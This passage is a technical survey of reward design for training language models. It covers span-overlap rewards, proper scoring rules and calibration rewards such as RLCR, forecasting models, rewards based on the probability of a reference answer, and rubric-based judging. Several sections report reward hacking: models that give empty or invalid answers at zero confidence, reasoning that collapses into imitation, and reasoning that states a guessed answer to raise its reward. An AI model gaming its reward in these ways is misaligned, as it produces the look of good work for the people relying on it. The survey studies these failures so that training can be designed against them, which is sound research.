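| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Expected IoU | Chance that IoU is at least 0.5 |
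|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5–15 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0–15 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0–20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The best answer is 0–10 under exact match, 0–15 under graded IoU, and 0–20 under a pass mark of 0.5, because 0–20 always passes. The IoU answer includes the first five seconds, although they belong to the event with a probability of only 0.4. For models that outline objects in images, *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) restates a similar result, Dai and Li's theorem that the outline with the highest expected IoU takes pixels in order of probability, down to a cut-off that depends on the whole image. The theorem assumes that pixels are independent, which the seconds of a clip are not, but the best span under IoU here also takes the seconds in order of probability.

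Whether the wider spans are a fault depends on what the user does next. For someone reviewing footage of an accident, who must not miss it, 0–20 is best. An editor who will trim the clip by hand loses little with 0–15, which contains the whole event 70% of the time. But both spans are longer than the event, so a program that cuts the clip automatically will leave in material that doesn't belong. Exact match favors 0–10, which misses the event completely 30% of the time. It is still the right reward when a near miss is worthless, such as when the span has to match a log entry.

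The pass-mark reward is the most sensitive of these to its exact threshold. If the rule is "more than 0.5" instead of "at least 0.5", 0–20 goes from always passing to never passing, and 0–15 becomes the best answer. With a pass mark of 0.7, no span passes more than 40% of the time, and 0–10 is as good as any. A developer could easily lower the pass mark from 0.7 to 0.5 without expecting the model's answers to double in length.

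### Rewarding an honest probability

None of these answers shows how unsure the model was. A developer can ask the model for a probability and score it once the truth is known. A scoring rule is proper if no report earns a higher expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report earns less. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better, and as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

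To use it as a reward, developers reverse the sign. If the true probability is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $q$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $q = p$. For an event with a 70% chance, stating 70% scores −0.21 on average, stating 50% scores −0.25, and stating 100% scores −0.30.

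Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between $q$ and the outcome. The expected reward is then $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which increases linearly with $q$ whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. For the same 70% event, the expected reward is 0.70 for reporting $q = 1$ and 0.58 for reporting $q = 0.7$, so training would produce a model that is always certain.

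A model can be well calibrated and still tell the user very little, for example by giving every event the same average frequency. The Brier score also rewards informative forecasts, because the remaining term, $-p(1-p)$, shrinks as the evidence moves the true probability towards 0 or 1. (If the model outputs its probability as a number and not as text, developers can minimise the scoring rule directly, without reinforcement learning. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, choose this route for a classifier of court documents, since it has the same optimum without the noise of sampling.)

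### Answers with a stated confidence

An exact-match reward charges nothing for a confident error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to it and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for an incorrect one, the reward is

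$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

A correct answer earns 1 at full confidence, and an incorrect one earns −1. At zero confidence, both earn 0. For an answer that is correct with probability $p$, the best confidence is $q = p$, as derived above, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the policy earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that answer's $p$ as its confidence. At the optimum, calibration therefore doesn't reduce accuracy.

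The reward needs the correctness term because, under honest reporting, the Brier term alone has an expected value of $-p(1-p)$, which is as high for an answer that is sure to be wrong as for one that is sure to be right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, its accuracy fell to zero. The model achieved perfect calibration by giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

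The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. But if it replaces the Brier term, the expected reward for an honest report becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative unless $p$ is 0 or above about 0.65. An honest attempt with an even chance of success earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The general condition, for a penalty $S(q,c)$ and a bonus of $\lambda$ for being correct, is that $S(q,1) - S(q,0)$ must never exceed $\lambda$. For the Brier score this difference is $1 - 2q$, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0. A larger bonus therefore narrows the range in which wrong answers pay, but no finite bonus removes it.

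Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, or could give the invalid answer −1. With the Brier term, it was right 34.4% of the time, but with the logarithmic term it answered −1 with zero confidence on nearly every problem. This did not happen on real questions. A model trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, reached 59.5% accuracy with the logarithmic term and 62.1% with the Brier term.

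The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers grouped by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six datasets the model did not train on.

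| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The drop from 0.37 to 0.03 slightly overstates RLCR's advantage, because the model trained only on correctness was never rewarded for stating its confidence. The classifier is a stronger baseline, and RLCR still did slightly better without needing a second large model. In mathematics, accuracy was again almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%) and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier also reached 0.10. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09, so most of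 the improvement came from the reward.

Calibration carried over only partly to new subjects. An ECE of 0.21 means stated confidence still missed actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The model could also assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. The gains varied with the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

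A simpler reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one and 0.5 for "I don't know". The model maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above one half and abstaining otherwise, so it learns little beyond which side of that threshold it is on. In the same HotpotQA experiment, a model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.31 when it had to answer every question and state its confidence.

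### Several plausible answers

A doctor who sees a patient with fever and abdominal pain may want a list of possible diagnoses, and a single answer with 40% confidence leaves out the rest of the list. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to this case. The model writes $K$ different answers $a_i$, each with its own confidence $q_i$. If $c_i$ is 1 when $a_i$ is among the accepted answers and 0 otherwise, the reward is

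$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2.$$

When only one answer is acceptable, the first sum is 1 if that answer appears anywhere in the list. The model can therefore include a less likely possibility, which a single-answer reward would train it to leave out.

On DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases in which several diagnoses can count as correct, a model trained to give three answers found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case using 510 tokens. Three separate samples from a single-answer model trained with ordinary RLCR found 0.65 using 1,378 tokens. The three-answer model's confidences were accurate, with an ECE of 0.04 over all the answers. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The reward probably explains part of this drop, because it adds up the list regardless of order and so doesn't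 train the model to put its best diagnosis first. The single-answer model is the better choice for someone who will act on one diagnosis.

On short programming tasks, the first answer's accuracy also rose, from 27% to 48%, although the untrained model already reached 37% when prompted for several programs.

On HotpotQA with key paragraphs missing, the model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, so their confidences should usually have added up to far less than 1. The model still tended to make them add up to 1, and the calibration error of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit that exploration during training didn't break. The incentive to break it was also weak. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score to accurate confidences, but another part of the reward can easily outweigh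 that incentive. If each of three answers has a 9% chance of being right, stating 33% for each instead of 9% lowers the expected reward by about 0.06, while finding one more correct answer adds at least 1 before the Brier term.

### Training forecasters

Forecasting suits these rewards particularly well because the answer is unknown when the model makes its prediction but can be checked later. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with each of five strictly proper rules on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, then tested each version on 965 others. Before this training, the model had a Brier score of 0.186. Answering every question with the 28.5% frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.204. Training with the Brier or the logarithmic score improved the model's score to 0.165, and the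 other three rules gave scores between 0.168 and 0.173.

Why should rules with the same optimum lead to different models? For a smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected reward at a stated probability $q$ can be written as

$$(p - q)\,w(q).$$

The slope is zero at $q = p$ for every such rule, but the weight $w(q)$ determines how strongly training corrects a forecast $q$ that differs from $p$. The Brier score has the same weight everywhere. The logarithmic score has a weight of $1/(q(1-q))$, so it corrects errors most strongly near 0 and 1. Another rule, Beta(8,8), concentrates its weight around one half, where it is more than 1,000 times as large as at 10%, so it barely corrects a forecast of 10% that should have been 3%. Most events in this dataset did not happen, so low probabilities mattered, and Beta(8,8) left the largest calibration error of the five rules (0.095, compared with 0.043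 for the logarithmic score and 0.110 before training).

Those numbers come from one training run per rule with shared settings, so the small differences mean little. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds, the small gaps in overall performance depended on the seed. The improvement over the untrained model is much better supported than any ranking of the rules.

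*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that also has to find its own evidence, by searching news articles published before the forecast date, and then give a probability for each possible outcome. Training used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. For most events, the model made forecasts at several dates before the event resolved, so one outcome could score several forecasts. On 230 later events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. A run that used only one date per event reached a Brier score of 0.668. These Brier scores sum the squared errors over all outcomes and can reach 2, so they are not comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues.

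To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues swapped the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Better articles improved either model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities. The prediction market crowd still had a better logarithmic score than the trained model.

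The optimiser can undo the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Subtracting the group's mean reward preserves this incentive, but dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, can change it. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the policy's forecasts cluster around 80%. Near that value, a small change in the forecast alters the Brier reward four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so the rewards in the group are also spread four times as widely. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, and with it much of the penalty for overconfidence. According to the formula Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, the update then pulls the forecasts towards about 94%, and this target rises further as the forecasts rise.

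Experimental results match the formula. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO to predict chance events became highly overconfident, while two methods without this division stayed well calibrated. Ye and colleagues trained their forecaster with and without the division. Under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, the division made the probabilities too extreme and worsened the scores but hardly changed accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

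## Using the probability of a reference answer as the reward

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might come next. A program can read this probability directly from the model, while a forecaster trained with a scoring rule has to write its probability down. Several research groups use the probability of the reference answer to grade reasoning. The more probable the reference answer is after a chain of reasoning, the higher the reward. The method needs a reference answer but no answer checker. In its basic form, it ignores the answer the policy wrote, whereas string-overlap rewards compare that answer with the reference.

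### From reasoning to reward

The policy first writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$. A program cuts the response off where the answer begins and puts the reference answer $a^*$ there instead. The policy then processes the combined text once, which gives a probability for each token of the reference:

$$p_t = \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_1, \dots, a^*_{t-1}).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. When the question is what Australia's capital is, the probability of "Canberra" might be 0.95 after reasoning about a new city built for the parliament, but 0.1 after reasoning focused on the country's largest city.

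Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this product as the reward and call the method VeriFree:

$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t} p_t.$$

This reward equals the average exact-match reward for the same reasoning. If the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time, exact match gives a reward of 1 for 30% of samples and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The two have the same expected update, but VeriFree removes the randomness from sampling the answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its gradient estimate never has a higher variance. The equivalence holds only if a single string counts as correct.

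Because the reward itself depends on the policy's parameters, the update has two parts:

$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z).$$

The first makes good reasoning more likely, and in practice it uses the reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. The second trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, which is a form of imitation that gets less weight when the reasoning doesn't support the reference.

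The last character of the tag that opens the answer can merge with neighbouring characters into one token, and this merge may differ between the policy's answer and the reference. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the cut just before that character. Training was unstable in a version without this adjustment.

### One unlikely token

A single unlikely token can make the product of the token probabilities very small. Suppose a reference has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The table shows the results of different formulas, and how those results change if the last probability rises to 0.05.

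| Reward | Formula | Last token 0.01 | Last token 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −4.82 | −3.21 |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t$ | −1.61 | −1.07 |

The full probability rises fivefold, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the arithmetic mean for this reason. The mean is the fairer score if the unlikely token is only a synonym that the policy would not have picked. But if that token is the name of the drug in a medical answer, reasoning that nearly rules out the right drug still gets a reward of 0.60.

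Later tokens can also raise the mean for reasons unrelated to the reasoning, because the policy predicts each one with the earlier reference tokens already in place. After "Can", for example, "berra" is nearly certain even if the reasoning favoured Sydney. But every rollout in the group gets the same increase, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it.

The average log-probability is the log-probability divided by the number of tokens in the reference. All rollouts for a prompt share one reference, so the two give identical advantages if the optimiser also divides by the group's standard deviation. With centring only, prompts with longer references tend to get larger updates under the plain log-probability. Another method, NOVER, uses perplexity,

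$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log p_t\right),$$

which is the inverse of the geometric mean, so lower is better. It ranks the rollouts within each group by this number. Ranking keeps the order and discards the gaps, so perplexities of 2, 3 and 300 count the same as 2, 3 and 4.

JEPO scores the group as a whole by the logarithm of the average probability, so one successful chain of reasoning can make up for several failures. If one chain gives the reference answer a probability of 0.5 and three others each give it 0.001, the group's score is −2.07, whereas averaging the four logarithms would give −5.35.

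### The first results

Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only those with answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across fourteen subject areas, the largest model (8 billion parameters) improved from 59.8% to 67.2%. A comparison run that used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers reached 65.9%. For the smallest model, the two methods scored about the same (46.9% and 47.0%).

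Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, without the length limit. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks in mathematics and other subjects.

| Model | Start | Rule-based checker | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

When they retrained VeriFree on the same Qwen model, it averaged 49.4. The choice of mean or product made an even larger difference within their own method. When they used the full probability instead of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

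### Short answers and long ones

These benchmarks mostly ask for short answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the rewards on both short and long answers with the same training setup, using one Llama and one Qwen model with 3 billion parameters each. The short-answer training data came from MATH and DeepScaleR, two collections of maths problems with about 7,000 and 39,000 examples. The long-answer data were proofs from NuminaMath and general instructions from Alpaca, with about 50,000 examples each. The imitation baseline learned to write the reference answer directly after the prompt, without reasoning.

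All the rewards worked on the maths problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs, when the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Full probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
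| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Imitation | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues state that every probability-based reward beat exact match with these groups of 32 rollouts. Their figures show a small exception for Qwen on DeepScaleR, and most of the gaps are within a point or two. The safer reading is that the probability of the reference can replace a checker on such problems without lowering accuracy. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) reports a similar result with a log-probability reward. This reward and a right-or-wrong reward both averaged 31.5% on mathematics and science, while the log-probability reward scored higher on general-knowledge tests (36.4% versus 34.6%).

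The rewards do differ when the model samples its answer. Qwen's accuracy on DeepScaleR was then 38.6% with exact match and 36.8% with the full probability, but only 25.8% with the log-probability. This is because the log-probability is a proper scoring rule (the logarithmic score) and the full probability is not. Suppose that, for prompts with similar evidence, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%. The full-probability reward is highest on average when the policy gives A a probability of 1, while the log-probability reward is highest at 0.6. A is the most probable answer under both policies, so picking the most probable answer is right 60% of the time with either. Sampling from the second policy is right only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time.

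In return, the log-probability reward makes models less confident when they are wrong. Qwen's perplexity on the DeepScaleR references was 1.8 with this reward, 15.3 with the full probability and 34.9 with exact match. Someone who trains with log-probabilities should therefore take the model's most probable answer, and may also get more useful uncertainty estimates.

The full probability of a long reference is too small to be a useful reward. The untrained Llama model had a perplexity of 3.62 on the proofs, or a typical token probability of about 0.28. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of around $10^{-112}$. Even at 0.9 per token, its probability would be below one in a billion. One chain of reasoning may make the proof a thousand times as likely as another, but both rewards and the difference between them are still practically zero. Taking the logarithm turns that factor of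 a thousand into a difference of 6.9, however small the probabilities are.

| Model and data | Start | Full probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | Imitation | Reasoning tokens before and after log-probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474, 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226, 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134, 14 |
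| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84, 17 |

The middle columns give perplexity on the references, so lower is better. Rewarding the full probability taught the models nothing about proofs, while rewarding the mean or the log-probability worked almost exactly as well as imitation. The last column shows that the log-probability runs ended with hardly any reasoning, since only a few tokens remained and some of those were formatting. These runs matched imitation because the models had learned to write the reference straight after the prompt, which amounts to imitation but takes more compute.

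The update for the log-probability reward makes this possible:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z).$$

Its second part has a weight of 1 instead of $R$, so the policy learns to write the reference even after useless reasoning. The first part shortened the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and found that, in the untrained models, longer chains for the same problem tended to make the reference less probable. On the maths problems, the reasoning also got shorter at first, but its length then recovered.

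To prevent the collapse, they tried penalizing short reasoning or moving far from the original model. This kept the reasoning long but made the references less probable. They also tried first training the model to write good answers after its own untrained reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results still only matched imitation. An earlier experiment with JEPO trained about ten times as long and eventually overtook imitation on long answers, so more computation may help.

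Kwiatkowski and colleagues call the log-probability of the reference answer the only reward that performs well in every setting. This claim is fair for short answers. For long answers, they measured only how probable the reference was, which is also what they trained the models to increase. They did not have anyone judge the proofs or responses that the models wrote.

### Right answers in other words

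Suppose the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference answer is "No". Sound reasoning may make the policy likely to answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic", which leaves little probability for "No". The reward is then low only because the wording differs.

To see how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues collected equivalent correct answers to a set of maths problems and retrained a small model with them, which improved accuracy slightly. This suggests that a single reference is usually enough in mathematics, where equivalent answers are mostly different notations for one value, but the result is little evidence about free text.

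Yu and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. Human annotators marked eight responses to each of 50 general questions, and the researchers measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. A rule-based checker did so 61% of the time and a specially trained checking model 69%. The mean token probability did better than both, even when a model with half a billion parameters computed it. The sample is small, but the result supports the claim that token probabilities can be used to identify sound reasoning that a rule would reject for its phrasing.

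Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, offer a more thorough remedy. Their reward, CER, scores the answer $a$ that the policy actually wrote. It asks how probable the reference is after the kinds of reasoning that lead to $a$:

$$\rho(a, a^*) = \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a)}\left[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z')\right] \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z_j)}.$$

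The program takes the $M$ chains of reasoning already sampled for the prompt and averages the reference's probability over them, weighting each chain by the probability it gives $a$. Suppose the reference is "No", and three chains give it probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01. If the same chains give "It is not deterministic" probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, that answer scores (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.56, though it doesn't share a word with the reference. "Yes", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9, scores 0.03.

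CER also gives credit to wrong answers that come from similar reasoning. In a training example with a reference answer of 14, the answer 14 received 0.752, 13 received 0.313 and 94 received almost nothing. The answer 13 probably scored well because the reasoning chains leading to it contain a small counting slip and could easily have ended in 14. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score to 13 being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't include numerical distance. The formula also fails when the reasoning doesn't determine the answer. If the policy is equally likely to write "yes" or "no" after every chain, both answers receive 0.5.

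In tests on Qwen3 models trained on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, CER had a small lead over the other single rewards. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | Exact match | Rule-based checker | VeriFree | Checking model | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 46.5 | 47.6 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 48.7 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.5 | 51.7 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 52.3 |

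VeriFree scored below exact match here, although it had matched or beaten a checking model in its original paper. This may be because Xiao and colleagues selected questions by subject and difficulty, without limiting the length of the reference answers. When they trained on mathematics instead, VeriFree beat exact match, and CER was about level with the rule-based checker. CER's gain also required more training time. With $M = 16$, training the smaller model took 67 hours, compared with 45 for exact match. With $M = 4$, it took 56 hours and the model still averaged 48.0.

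### A grader that learns along with the policy

In all these methods the policy computes its own reward, so the grader changes with every update. The same reasoning might score 0.2 early in training and 0.6 later. The reward can rise because the reasoning has improved, or only because the policy has learned the reference answers. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. The reference answer provides some independence, since a policy cannot get a high reward just by being consistent with itself.

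Zhou and colleagues report that the average probability of the reference and accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. Any two quantities that rise during a run will correlate, so the benchmark gains are better evidence. Their stronger argument concerns the part of the update that trains the policy to imitate the reference. Suppose the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left, but the reference is 6. A log-probability reward still trains the policy, at full weight, to write 6 after that reasoning, which may teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this part of the update little weight because 6 is improbable after that reasoning.

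Yu and colleagues leave out the imitation part and reinforce only what the policy wrote. They also subtract a baseline $r'$, the score of the reference when the policy answers without reasoning, and limit the result to between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{r} = \min\left(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\right).$$

Subtracting $r'$ is meant to remove credit for references that are easy to guess. But $r'$ is the same for every rollout in a group, so an optimiser that subtracts the group's mean would cancel it. The step would then affect training only through its lower limit, which gives 0 to any reasoning that makes the reference less probable than it would be with no reasoning. Without this step, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on another benchmark.

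A frozen grader avoids the drift. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a different task, predicting the next word of a text. The policy reads the text and writes its reasoning, and the grader, a separate model, then predicts the next word from that reasoning alone. The reward is the probability the grader gives to the actual next word.

### Reasoning that names the answer

The policy can't copy the reference, because it doesn't see it while writing, but it can state a guess. Writing "So the answer is 14" makes 14 almost certain to follow, with or without a derivation before it. Exact match has the same weakness. How much the policy gains by committing to a guess depends on the reward formula. Suppose 13 and 14 are equally likely to be right. Under the full probability, reasoning that gives each a probability of 0.5 earns 0.5, and reasoning that gives one 0.99 and the other 0.01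 earns the same on average. Under the log-probability, the first earns −0.69 and the second averages −2.31, so the policy does better by keeping both possibilities open.

Shen and colleagues saw their policy drift towards naming answers even though its instructions asked for neutral reasoning. In one of their examples, Mary works in a hospital and deals with patients and medical staff, and the next word could be "nurse", "doctor" or another job. During training, some reasoning only listed a few candidate words or wrapped a favourite in longer prose. They added a penalty for narrowness. With $\tau$ for the reasoning, $C$ for the original text, $w^*$ for the actual next word and $P$ for the frozen model's predictions, the reward becomes

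$$P(w^* \mid \tau) - \alpha\,\lVert P(\cdot \mid \tau) - P(\cdot \mid C)\rVert_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.1. The penalty grows as the predictions from the reasoning move away from those that the frozen model makes from the text itself. Human raters found the resulting reasoning broader. On ten general reasoning tests, the penalty helped a Qwen model on seven but a Llama model on only two. It suits texts that can continue in many ways. For a question with one right answer, good reasoning should narrow the possibilities, and this penalty would work against it.

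Piao and Park's full method may even encourage models to announce the answer early. It gives extra credit to reasoning tokens that are more probable when the prompt includes the reference answer than under the original model without it. This raised average accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% in mathematics and science and from 36.4% to 37.0% on general tests. Including the answer should make useful steps more probable, but it should do the same for a sentence that simply states the answer. Piao and Park cap the adjustment so that it can't change the sign of a rollout's advantage, but the cap doesn't distinguish useful steps from statements of the answer.

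## Scoring against a list of criteria

Most of the rewards described so far compare a response with a reference answer or measure how probable that answer is. But a good medical explanation can take many forms, and a doctor would judge it by whether it includes certain facts and avoids certain errors. A rubric lists such criteria for one prompt. A language model, called the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and a program combines these decisions into a reward.

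### From marks to a reward

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric might contain four weighted criteria:

- explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (5)
- advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first (3)
- names paracetamol as the usual alternative (2)
- gives a dose of ibuprofen as safe (−4)

Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds for the response and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be its weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the normalised weighted sum

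$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A response earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each fault it avoids. The program then divides the total by the sum of all the weights, which is 14 here. The last column of the table shows a common alternative, which subtracts 4 if the response has the fault and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone.

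| Response | Normalised sum | Fault subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the bleeding risk and names paracetamol | 11/14 = 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Explains the bleeding risk and names paracetamol, but gives a dose | 7/14 = 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Only advises asking a pharmacist | 7/14 = 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Empty | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist, but gives a dose | 3/14 = 0.21 | −0.10 |

An empty response scores 4/14 just for avoiding the fault. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses the alternative formula to evaluate research reports, and *MetaRubric* (2026) also removes the credit for avoided faults, so an empty response scores zero. This matters less for training than it might seem, because for any one prompt the alternative score is a linear function of the normalised sum, here $(14R-4)/10$. Group standardisation removes both the shift and the scaling, so GRPO computes the same advantages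 from either score. If the program only centres the scores, the alternative gives advantages 1.4 times as large. The ranking changes only if the program also raises negative scores to zero, in which case the response that recommends a pharmacist and then gives a dose would tie with the empty one.

*PRBench* (2025) normalises the sum differently, by subtracting the lowest possible total and dividing by the range. One practical reason for this is that the score stays the same whether a rubric writer uses "gives a dose as safe" with a weight of −4 or "avoids giving a dose as safe" with a weight of 4.

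As with OneThinker's summed rewards, strengths can make up for faults, so a response that calls a dose safe ties with one that only sends the user to a pharmacist. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this, but it gives all five responses 0. The developer can instead show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a low mark to a response that calls the dose safe, whatever else it gets right. But the developer can't see how the judge weighed the criteria, and the weighting may change from one response to the next.

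### Writing and marking the criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the rubrics. Given a question and a reference answer, a model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge had to be able to check each criterion without outside knowledge. For a question about treating severe acidosis, the criteria included applying the right dosing formula, recommending about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours, and explaining why the doctor should give only part of the calculated amount. A response can meet all of these criteria without repeating any sentence from the reference answer.

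Pitfall criteria are easy to get wrong because the wording has to match the sign of the weight. One published medical rubric gives a weight of −1 to a criterion that begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault. A science rubric also gives −1 to "The answer must not incorrectly assume", which describes avoiding a fault. A program that subtracts a point whenever a negative criterion holds would penalise a response to the science question for avoiding the error. For training, Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively and gave them a positive weight.

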